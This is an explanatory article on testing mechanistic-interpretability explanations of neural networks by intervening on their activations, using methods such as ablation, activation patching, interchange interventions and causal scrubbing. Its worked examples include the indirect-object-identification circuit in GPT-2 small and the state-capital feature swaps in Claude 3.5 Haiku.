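# Testing explanations of neural networks by intervening on their activations

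## What it means to intervene on activations, and the steps of the test

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. To intervene on them, a researcher replaces some of these numbers partway through, lets the rest of the computation run as usual, and compares the new output with the original. If an explanation describes what a part of the network does, the researcher can use it to predict how changing that part should change the output. If the output doesn't change as predicted, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

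The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal mechanisms of networks as well as their outputs. Anyone with a network's code can inspect every number in it and follow the arithmetic line by line. However, the Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to these methods that this does not answer the questions people have, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly. An explanation here is a higher-level claim about which internal parts or variables produce a behaviour, and how.

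### Inside a transformer

Most of the experiments study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The usual choice is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A final normalisation turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

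At each token position GPT-2 small keeps a vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. The vector starts out as a learned code for the token plus a learned code for its position. Twelve layers then update it in turn. Each layer consists of 12 attention heads followed by a block of 3,072 neurons, and both read the stream and add their results to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

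x ← x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x), then x ← x + m(x)

Here x is the residual stream, each h is the output of one head, and m is the output of the neuron block. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits. Because layers only add to the stream, a head in layer 10 can read something a head in layer 2 wrote.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes weights that sum to 1 over that position and all earlier ones. It does this by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each of those positions. It then adds up their "value" vectors in proportion to the weights and writes a transformed version of the total into the stream. A head "attends to" a token when the weight on that token is large. Neurons work on one position at a time. Each takes a weighted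 sum of the stream there and passes it through a nonlinear function.

That makes 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

### The running example

The natural next word after the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so the task of picking the right name is called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small does this task. They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

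They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects that were each one token long. Their main behaviour score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name. Over 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means the network gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since many other words could also follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy for the same network, 79.7%, presumably because "Mary" there has to beat every other token and not just "John".

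This is a 2022 result on a small 2019 model, and Wang and colleagues noted that the leading models of their day were already orders of magnitude larger. The example is useful because researchers have run many different tests on the same mechanism, so their results can be compared. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* also lists practical advantages: the network gets some prompts right and others wrong, a one-token answer is easy to score, and the templates vary in controlled ways.

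### Why reading activations is not enough

The best-known way to study a network without intervening on it is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property, such as the tense of a verb, from a layer's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) date the heyday of probing to between 2016 and 2019 and credit it with revealing many kinds of information in activations. They also caution that finding information in activations supports only limited conclusions, because a network may carry information that it never uses.

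*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives three numbers and returns their sum. It has three internal units. The first holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last input. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. On the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Overwriting the first unit with 9 leaves the output at 6, because the network doesn't use that unit to compute its answer. Yet a probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly on every input, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the network adds those two numbers first and the third afterwards.

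Something similar happens in trained networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. Yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences from these models with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Probes did not do noticeably better on models trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models started with, since accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63% in a related experiment with random starting vectors. The models used older designs than the transformer, so the exact figures may not hold for transformers, but the distinction between information being present and being used still applies.

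Probe results therefore need careful reading. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, lists the conclusions researchers have drawn from good probe scores, on matters ranging from the general quality of a layer's activations to how the network does its task, and finds some better founded than others. Another form of observation is to collect the inputs on which a component is most active and guess what they have in common, but this can also mislead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction in activation space, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

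Observation is still a good source of hypotheses. The Stanford AI Lab recommends using probes to narrow down where a large network might encode a variable before intervening there.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Interventions differ mainly in what the researcher puts in place of the original activation.

Ablation removes a component's information by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on an unrelated input. For example, one might set the output of head 9.9 to its average and see whether the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results. They observed that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the network may depend on the average. They instead used averages over prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which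 name occurs twice but keeps the rest of the sentence structure.

Patching is a more specific intervention that replaces an activation with the value it takes on another chosen input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher records a component's activation on "the capital of Italy is" and inserts it into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment cannot show whether the component carries information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

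Patching can run in either direction between two prompts, such as the original prompt about Mary and John and a changed prompt that ends "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer.

- Noising starts from the original prompt and inserts a value from the changed one. Example: patch head 9.9 in this way and see how far the lead of "Mary" falls.
- Denoising starts from the changed prompt and inserts a value from the original. Example: patch the same head and see how far "Mary" recovers.

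*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring how much a component matters, and shows that noising and denoising can rank the same components differently. The paper also lists the names used in the literature for the basic operation: activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention.

In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations to shift the network's behaviour. For example, the researcher can subtract the average activation on rude replies from the average on polite ones, add the difference at some layer while the network writes, and check whether the text becomes more polite. If it does, this shows that adding the vector can change the behaviour, but not that the network relies on that direction when it runs without steering.

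### Where the methods come from

Ablation applies the reasoning of lesion studies to neural networks. Nineteenth-century neurologists such as Paul Broca inferred what a brain region does from the abilities patients lost when disease or injury damaged it. In a neural network, the experimenter can choose exactly what to ablate and can undo the ablation afterward.

Patching has a different origin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a statistical technique that splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health. Aspirin is the intermediate variable in that example, and Vig and colleagues used a neuron or an attention head instead.

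Their subject was gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio rose to 13.1. That change is the total effect of the edit. To find how much of it passes through a given neuron, they kept the word "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". The resulting change is the neuron's indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write it as a subtraction:

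indirect effect = m(normal run on x) − m(run on x with V set to v′)

where m is the behaviour score, x the input, V the component and v′ the replacement value. In a related experiment on attention, with sentences in which "she" became "he", Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. They enjoyed an advantage that no clinical trial has. A doctor can never see how the same patient would have fared without the drug, whereas a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network under any intervention.

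The third strand came from Geiger and colleagues in 2021. They write the explanation as a small algorithm with named variables, search for a place in the network that might hold each variable, and test the match with interchange interventions. For example, the hypothesis might be that a network adds the first two numbers, stores the result, and adds the third. Researchers run the algorithm on 1, 2, 3 but replace the stored sum with the one from 4, 5, 6, so the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. They then make the same swap in the network at the place that supposedly holds the sum. If the network also returns 12, and agrees with the algorithm for every other pair of inputs, that place does the job of the stored sum. In the three-unit network above, making this swap at the first unit leaves the output at 6, so the explanation that the probe suggested fails. Researchers report interchange intervention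 accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the algorithm and network agree. This test is more precise than ablation because it predicts a particular output, whereas an ablation test often predicts only that performance will get worse.

### The published circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit mainly by path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another along chosen routes. They first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those, and so on back towards the input. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven classes.

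| Class | Heads | Role in the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
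| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same kind of signal by a longer route |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position after it, where the induction heads pick it up |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

The heads follow the three-step procedure for solving the task in order. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the last position, where it alters the queries of the name movers. The name movers would otherwise attend to either name, but the signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary", which they copy to the output. The role of the negative name movers is unclear, though Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the loss from confident mistakes.

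Wang and colleagues gathered separate evidence for each role. For example, to check that name movers copy names in general, they simulated each head attending fully to a single name and looked at what it would write. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they ablated every head outside the circuit, the score stayed at 87% of its normal value. Their account covers only attention heads. They left the neuron blocks intact throughout and did not explain what those blocks contribute.

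### The loop

Testing an explanation by intervention is a cycle of six steps: state an explanation, derive a prediction, intervene, measure, revise, and choose the next intervention. Sharkey and colleagues describe much the same cycle for reverse engineering, where researchers break a network into parts, describe what the parts do, test the descriptions, and return to an earlier step when a test fails. They add that researchers in the field have too often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

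One part of the IOI work illustrates the six-step cycle. The S-inhibition heads make the name movers avoid "John", and Wang and colleagues used six patching conditions to determine exactly what those heads write.

1. State an explanation. Say that the heads pass on the identity of the repeated name, "John", and nothing else.
2. Derive a prediction. If so, replacing their output with the output from a prompt that has the same layout but other names should leave the name movers with no way to tell "Mary" from "John", and the score should drop to around zero.
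3. Intervene. Patch all four heads from such prompts and recompute everything after them.
4. Measure. The average score falls from 3.55 to 2.45, which is a long way from zero.
5. Revise. Something other than the name must be getting through. The patched prompts kept the order of the names, so perhaps the heads also pass on the position of the first "John".
6. Choose the next intervention. Pick one that separates the two ideas: keep the repeated name as it is, but take the patch from a prompt that begins "When John and Mary". If position counts for little, the score should stay close to 3.55.

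The average score fell to −0.99, so the network now favoured "John" even though the patch carried the correct name. The full set of average scores follows.

| Name signal in the patch | Original position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The revised explanation can now be written as an equation. Wang and colleagues found that the score is close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the swapped one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or swapped name signal. The position signal therefore affects the score more than twice as much as the name signal. The equation's average error is 7% of the normal score. For a patch with both signals swapped, it gives −3.30, and the measured score was −3.16.

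This result prompted a second pass through the loop. If the S-inhibition heads only relay the position, some earlier component must supply it, and the duplicate token and induction heads were the obvious candidates. Patching those heads from prompts with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop in score caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching them from prompts with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. So the earlier heads supply the position, and the identity of the name must come from elsewhere.

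Wang and colleagues also tested whether the signal encodes an absolute position, such as "fourth token", or a relative one. When they patched in activations from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "John"s, the score barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This counts against an absolute position and in favour of a relative one. They did not investigate how the induction heads produce such a signal, which earlier work had not found them doing.

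## Stating an explanation so that an intervention can refute it

The S-inhibition experiment led Wang and colleagues to revise their first explanation because that explanation predicted a specific score, about zero, and the measured score was 2.45. If they had written only that these heads help the network keep track of names, scores of zero, 2.45 and −0.99 would all have fitted the explanation, and they would have had no reason to revise it.

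*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that a refutable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. The vague claim about names identifies particular heads but includes no prediction or criterion. The paper draws on earlier criticism by Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that parts of the field put building intuition ahead of stating hypotheses. In their view, attention heatmaps and pictures of what a component responds to often describe a network without making a testable claim about its mechanism.

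To turn a description into a prediction, a researcher must specify which activations to change, what to replace them with, which prompts to use, and what the output should then be. For example, "head 9.9 deals with names" might become "head 9.9 copies the name it attends to". To test this, the researcher can record the head's output on "When Anna and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and insert it into a run on the same prompt with "Mary" in place of "Anna". If the claim is right, the logit of "Anna" should rise and that of "Mary" should fall. If neither changes, that is evidence against the claim.

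### Necessary, sufficient, or carrying a variable

People who say that a component "matters" for a behaviour can mean quite different things, and each meaning calls for its own intervention.

| Claim | Intervention | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The component is necessary | Ablate it and leave the rest alone | The behaviour survives |
| The component is sufficient | Ablate everything else | The behaviour breaks down |
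| The component carries a variable | Replace its activation with one from an input where the variable has another value | The output is not the one that the new value implies |

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a clear test of necessity. Nanda and Lieberum had claimed that a small network does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) using a few key frequencies in its activations. Setting those frequencies to zero greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Setting random other frequencies to zero had no effect. Without that comparison, the increase could have been a reaction to any disturbance.

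The 87% score that Wang and colleagues obtained after ablating every head outside their circuit is evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but it doesn't show that each head in it is necessary. If two heads both copy the right name and either one is enough, neither is necessary, and ablating them one at a time may show no effect. If the answer instead depends on two signals from different heads, both heads are necessary and neither is sufficient on its own.

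A successful necessity test also doesn't show what the component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. For example, suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain impairs singing at once, but birds with a permanent lesion to the same region recover. The sudden intervention had disrupted other regions downstream, so the immediate impairment didn't reliably show what the silenced region itself contributes.

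The claim that a component carries a variable is more demanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria for it from Harding:

- Information: a probe can read the variable from the activations.
- Use: removing the information makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: inserting activations from an input with a different value makes the network more likely to mistake the present input for one with that value.

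Probes test whether activations carry information, and ablations test whether the network uses it. Testing whether activations can misrepresent something requires a patch. This test is the hardest of the three to pass by accident, because the researcher has to predict which mistake the network will make.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction, the framework behind the interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues, makes claims about variables precise. The researcher matches each variable of the algorithm (the high-level model) to a place in the network and assumes a map from the activations there to the variable's values. If the algorithm and the network give the same output under every matched swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

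Adding three numbers, a, b and c, also shows which wrong explanations a swap can expose. The hypothesis is again that the network stores S = a + b at a place P before it adds c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), so S is 3 and the output is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 1), so S is 9 and the output is 10. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activation at P from the source run into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

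The researcher doesn't have to know how the network encodes the number 9, only that the activation came from an input on which S equals 9.

If the output is not 12, its value hints at what P actually holds. The table below assumes that the rest of the network supplies whatever P does not.

| What P holds | Output after patching |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| The total, a + b + c | 10 |
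| Only a, or only b | 9 |
| Only c | 4 |
| a + c, or b + c | 7 |

The source input determines which explanations the test can distinguish. With (4, 5, 3) as the source, the output would be 12 whether P held S or the total, because c would be the same in both runs. With (0, 3, 1), S would be 3 in both runs, so the hypothesis would predict 6, the same output as if the network ignored P. Even the pair used here can't distinguish P holding only a from P holding only b, because a and b both rise by 3 between base and source. With (4, 7, 1) as the source, the output would be 9 if P held only a and 11 if it held only b.

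An output of 12 eliminates every row except the first, but it doesn't prove that P stores a sum. P might store 4 and 5 separately, and a later step might add them, in which case the output would still be 12. No source input could distinguish these two cases, because a patch that replaces everything at P moves both numbers together.

The Stanford AI Lab treats the number c as a second variable, w, which needs its own place in the network and is tested in the same way. Patching only the place for w from the source above should give 3 + 1 = 4. The researcher can also take S from one source and w from another to check that the network combines them as the algorithm does. If patching a part of the network never changes the output, that part plays no role in the computation. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the whole network only if each of the algorithm's variables has a place that passes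 the test.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

With three single-digit numbers there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so a computer could check them all. For text that is impossible, and trained networks seldom agree with a simple algorithm every time anyway. Researchers therefore test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = share of tested pairs (x, s) for which N(x, with P set to P(s)) = H(x, with S set to S(s))

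N is the network, H is the algorithm, x is the base input and s is the source input. P(s) and S(s) are the values of the place and the variable when the input is s.

An IIA figure means little unless we know what a wrong hypothesis would score. Suppose that a researcher draws the digits at random and P plays no role in the computation. The patched network then gives its usual answer, which matches the algorithm's when base and source have the same a + b, as they do in 6.7% of pairs. A place that holds only a would score 10%, because it gives the right answer whenever the two inputs have the same b. Both figures are far from 100%, so the test clearly distinguishes these wrong hypotheses from a correct one. But if the network only had to report whether the total is odd or even, an unused place would score 50%, and an IIA of 60% would be much weaker evidence than it sounds.

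A low score can also be hard to interpret, because the test covers the algorithm and the choice of place together. The Stanford AI Lab warns that someone who tests the wrong places may miss a structure. If P scores about the same as a place the network doesn't use, that counts against the claim "the network holds a + b at P". But the network might still hold a + b somewhere else, possibly in a subspace spread across several neurons, which a search method would have to learn. To reject the algorithm, the researcher would have to rule out the other places too.

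A network can perform its task with perfect accuracy and still have imperfect IIA, as models did in a 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues that the Stanford AI Lab cites. An extreme case would be a network that had memorised the answers to all 1,000 sums, since it might have no place that holds a + b. Such solutions are unsystematic by the standard of the algorithm, and ordinary testing on held-out examples would not reveal this. Geiger and colleagues also turned the test into a training method that penalises the network whenever its output after a patch differs from the algorithm's. Under this method, the addition network would learn to return 12 after the patch in the example above, as well as 6 on the unpatched input.

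### Causal scrubbing

The patches so far were meant to change the output in a particular way. In causal scrubbing, the researcher instead replaces activations in every way that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

An explanation permits two kinds of replacement. If an activation is irrelevant under the explanation, the researcher can replace it with its value on any other input. If the activation represents some variable under the explanation, the replacement value must come from an input on which that variable is the same. In the addition example, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) both have a + b = 3, so swapping P between them should not change either output.

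Redwood Research explains the procedure with a network that has to say whether either of its first two input numbers is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. Starting from the reference input (5, 6, 7), a scrubbed run could go like this:

1. For A, pick a random input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
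2. For B, pick another whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. For C, pick any input at all.
4. Within A, replace the second and third numbers as well, since the explanation says that A ignores them. Do the same for the first and third numbers within B.
5. Compute D and the output from these borrowed activations, and compare the answer with the right answer for the reference input.

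After many such runs, the researcher compares the average loss with the network's normal loss. If A also depended on the second number, the random values replacing that number would probably raise the loss.

The method can also catch the mistake in the three-unit network from the previous section, where the first unit holds a + b but the output copies the second unit. Someone who thinks the first and third units determine the output must treat the second as irrelevant. Scrubbing then replaces the second unit's value with its value on a random input, and the network returns that input's total.

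To test whether a component is irrelevant, Redwood Research prefers to replace its output with a value from a random real input rather than with zero or an average. "Irrelevant" here means that the component carries no relevant information about the particular input being studied. A value from a random input cuts the connection to that input while keeping the component within its usual range. The claim is not that the network leaves the output unused, because then replacing it with enormous numbers would do no harm, and in practice that would wreck the network.

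In one application, the team tested an explanation of a small transformer that judges whether a string of brackets balances. The explanation says that three heads pass the important information to the output. Two check that the string has as many opening as closing brackets and begins with an opening one, and the third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. More detailed versions say how the heads get this information. On the scale below, 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss after the correct labels are shuffled.

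| Explanation tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Three heads pass on the information | 93% |
| Plus the inputs of the two counting heads | 88% |
| Plus the input of the depth head | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. A single run for the most detailed version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs. Redwood Research concluded that its explanation was subtly wrong in several ways. A vague explanation recovers more performance partly because it makes fewer claims, so the table doesn't show that the shortest version is the best.

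The team also studied induction, in which a network that has seen "A B" earlier in a text and now sees "A" predicts "B". A simple explanation of how a two-layer network does this recovered only 35% of performance. A revised explanation recovered 86%, after several changes that included letting the attention heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

An explanation can score well and still omit something important. Some networks have a rule of thumb plus other components that suppress it when it doesn't apply, which may be what the negative name movers do. On prompts where the rule does apply, those components only worsen performance. Testing an explanation that leaves them out scrambles them, so the network performs better than it would with them intact. This hides how much of the behaviour the explanation fails to account for. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add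 detail to an explanation wherever this would change the score most.

The data also limit which tests are possible. If an explanation permits a swap only between texts with the same names at the same five positions, a dataset may not contain two such texts. And if two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects.

### Swapping Texas for California

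Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" with a probability of 98%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used matched swaps to test whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin.

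They first built a replacement model, an approximate copy of Haiku in which 30 million learned features replace the neurons. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and the team grouped the active ones under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". They traced the connections and found a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "say a capital", to "Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin". These routes describe the replacement model, so the team treated them as a hypothesis about Haiku and tested it by intervening on Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not relabel a feature to suit the result.

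Inhibiting the "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features but not the "say a capital" features, and that is what happened. The model still named state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and left "Texas" largely unchanged.

The swap tests a more specific prediction. If the answer depends on an intermediate "Texas" step, replacing "Texas" with another state should produce that state's capital. The team recorded the features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland, inhibited "Texas" in the Dallas run, and activated "California" in its place. The model answered "Sacramento". They report five such swaps, all of which gave the predicted capital.

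| Features put in place of "Texas" | City in the source prompt | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These results are good evidence that Haiku has an intermediate step on this prompt, and that the step can take values other than US states. A model that had only lost the information about Texas would be unlikely to answer "Constantinople".

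The five swaps provide much less evidence about how often Haiku works this way, because they all used the same Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also describe their examples as successes from a method that gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The swaps to the three places that are not US states needed features at 8 times strength, and the team suggests that these features fit less naturally into the circuit. If researchers can raise the strength until the answer changes, the prediction becomes "some strength will work", which is harder to refute than a prediction about one strength chosen in advance.

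A LessWrong post, *small models have a global workspace*, reports similar swaps on two-step questions in much smaller models. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly. In two versions of GPT-2, the intermediate answer could be read from the activations for 13 of 22 questions, but none of the 22 swaps put the predicted answer first. In three Qwen3 models, 32 of 73 swaps put it first. The GPT-2 results are consistent with activations containing information that the model doesn't use, although the swaps may also have missed the place where these models use the intermediate answer.

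### What to write down before the test

An experimenter who decides what counts as success after seeing the results can usually find something that qualifies. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay roughly the same. A written prediction for the California swap might look like the following, where the thresholds are only illustrative.

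- Scope: prompts of the form "the capital of the state containing [city] is", for 50 cities chosen in advance, leaving out any that the model gets wrong without an intervention.
- Intervention: inhibit the features of the original state and activate those of another at twice their normal strength. Try no other strengths.
- Size and sign: the new state's capital becomes the top answer in at least 80% of cases, and the probability of the old capital falls below 5%.
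- What stays unchanged: "say a capital" keeps at least 80% of its normal activity, and the model still completes unrelated sentences correctly.
- Control: unrelated features, inserted at the same strength, don't produce the new capital.
- What would count against the claim: the old capital stays on top, or the model names a large city in the new state that isn't the capital.

The last item distinguishes two ways the prediction can fail. If the original capital remains the top answer, the model may be using the shortcut from the city to its state's capital. If the model answers "Los Angeles", the inserted features do affect the output, but perhaps by making anything Californian more likely.

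Predicting that an intervention will fail can be just as useful. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes tests of the idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports on its own thoughts through a particular set of directions in the residual stream. Each direction corresponds to a token and raises the chance that the model will say it, now or later. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In one case it was about to say "Soccer", and swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction made it say "Rugby". Across 14 categories, swaps like this brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials, excluding items that were already in the top ten.

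That alone would not show that these directions are special, because other parts of the activations might work just as well. The researchers therefore recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a concept, and split them into the part that these directions capture and the remainder. To compare the two fairly, they scaled both to the same size before swapping and used a fixed criterion for success. The criterion was reaching the top five, which is a lower bar than becoming the model's answer. The first part contained only 6 to 7% of the variance but succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. If the remainder had done as well, that would have refuted the claim even though the "Rugby" swap worked.

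### Falsifiability as part of the definition

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of a mechanistic explanation. The explanation must also be about the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real entities inside the network, and trace a causal chain from input to output without gaps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which uses the same definition, takes falsifiability to mean that the explanation should yield testable predictions.

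Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case on the idea that a network has internal mechanisms about which an explanation can be right or wrong. Two explanations may predict the same outputs and still disagree about the steps in between. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching the network's outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching its intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness, and they think interpretability should aim for the latter. They compare the field to the natural sciences, where researchers make conjectures and try to refute them, and they want to exclude just-so stories that only give an illusion of understanding. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives a more practical reason, that people can reliably correct a claim only if some result could show it is wrong.

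A strict definition might exclude much of the field. According to the same paper, many current mechanistic interpretations lack a stable causal unit, predictable effects or clear criteria. It also describes the hypotheses in causal and mechanistic work as ranging from weakly to moderately falsifiable. If falsifiability comes in degrees, it is more useful for comparing explanations than for deciding what counts as one.

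Almost every explanation of a trained network is false if it has to be exactly right. Redwood Research admits that it is inconsistent about this. Causal scrubbing allows only replacements that would be perfectly equivalent if the explanation were true, but the team accepts explanations that don't preserve performance perfectly. It regards explanations as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn one that now looks sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi endorse the view that people can only interpret a network at a given level of precision, and that the right level depends on the explanation's purpose.

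These positions are compatible if the precision is part of the claim. "These three heads carry all the information that the bracket checker uses" is false, because scrubbing recovered only 93% of performance. "They account for at least 90% of its performance" passes the test, but it counts as a prediction only if someone chose the 90% threshold before running it.

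## Running the intervention and measuring its effect

Even when a prediction has a threshold, the experimenter still has to choose what to replace the original activation with, which prompts to use, where and how strongly to intervene, and how to score the output. These choices can change the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) reran published patching experiments with other settings and sometimes found different components to be important.

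The basic experiment was denoising, where the effect of a patch is the change it makes to the score on the changed prompt. Noising can rank the same components differently because some of them act as backups for others.

### What to insert

Each replacement value asks a slightly different question.

| Replacement | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the behaviour survive if the component writes nothing? | Later parts may fail only because they expect the component's usual output |
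| Average | Does it survive without what distinguishes this input from others? | The average may be a state the network never enters |
| Value on another input | Does the difference between the two inputs pass through here? | The patch can't reveal information that both inputs share |
| Noise | Does the behaviour depend on the information under the noise? | The noise may also break unrelated mechanisms |

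Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with using values from another input. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding strong random noise to the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower" and then restoring activations to see which ones brought back "Paris". The neuron blocks in the early and middle layers mattered most. Zhang and Nanda repeated this with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring neuron blocks at a time, and saw a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum", they saw hardly any peak. Across different numbers of restored blocks, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. The evidence that these layers hold the fact is therefore weaker than the noise experiments suggested. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacing tokens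 gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda also looked for the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With probability as the score, token replacement detected one of the three name movers and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads. Noise also made the duplicate token head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. The head's usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared under noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise to the token vectors breaks early heads like this one. They recommend token replacement because it gives the network a prompt it could have received anyway.

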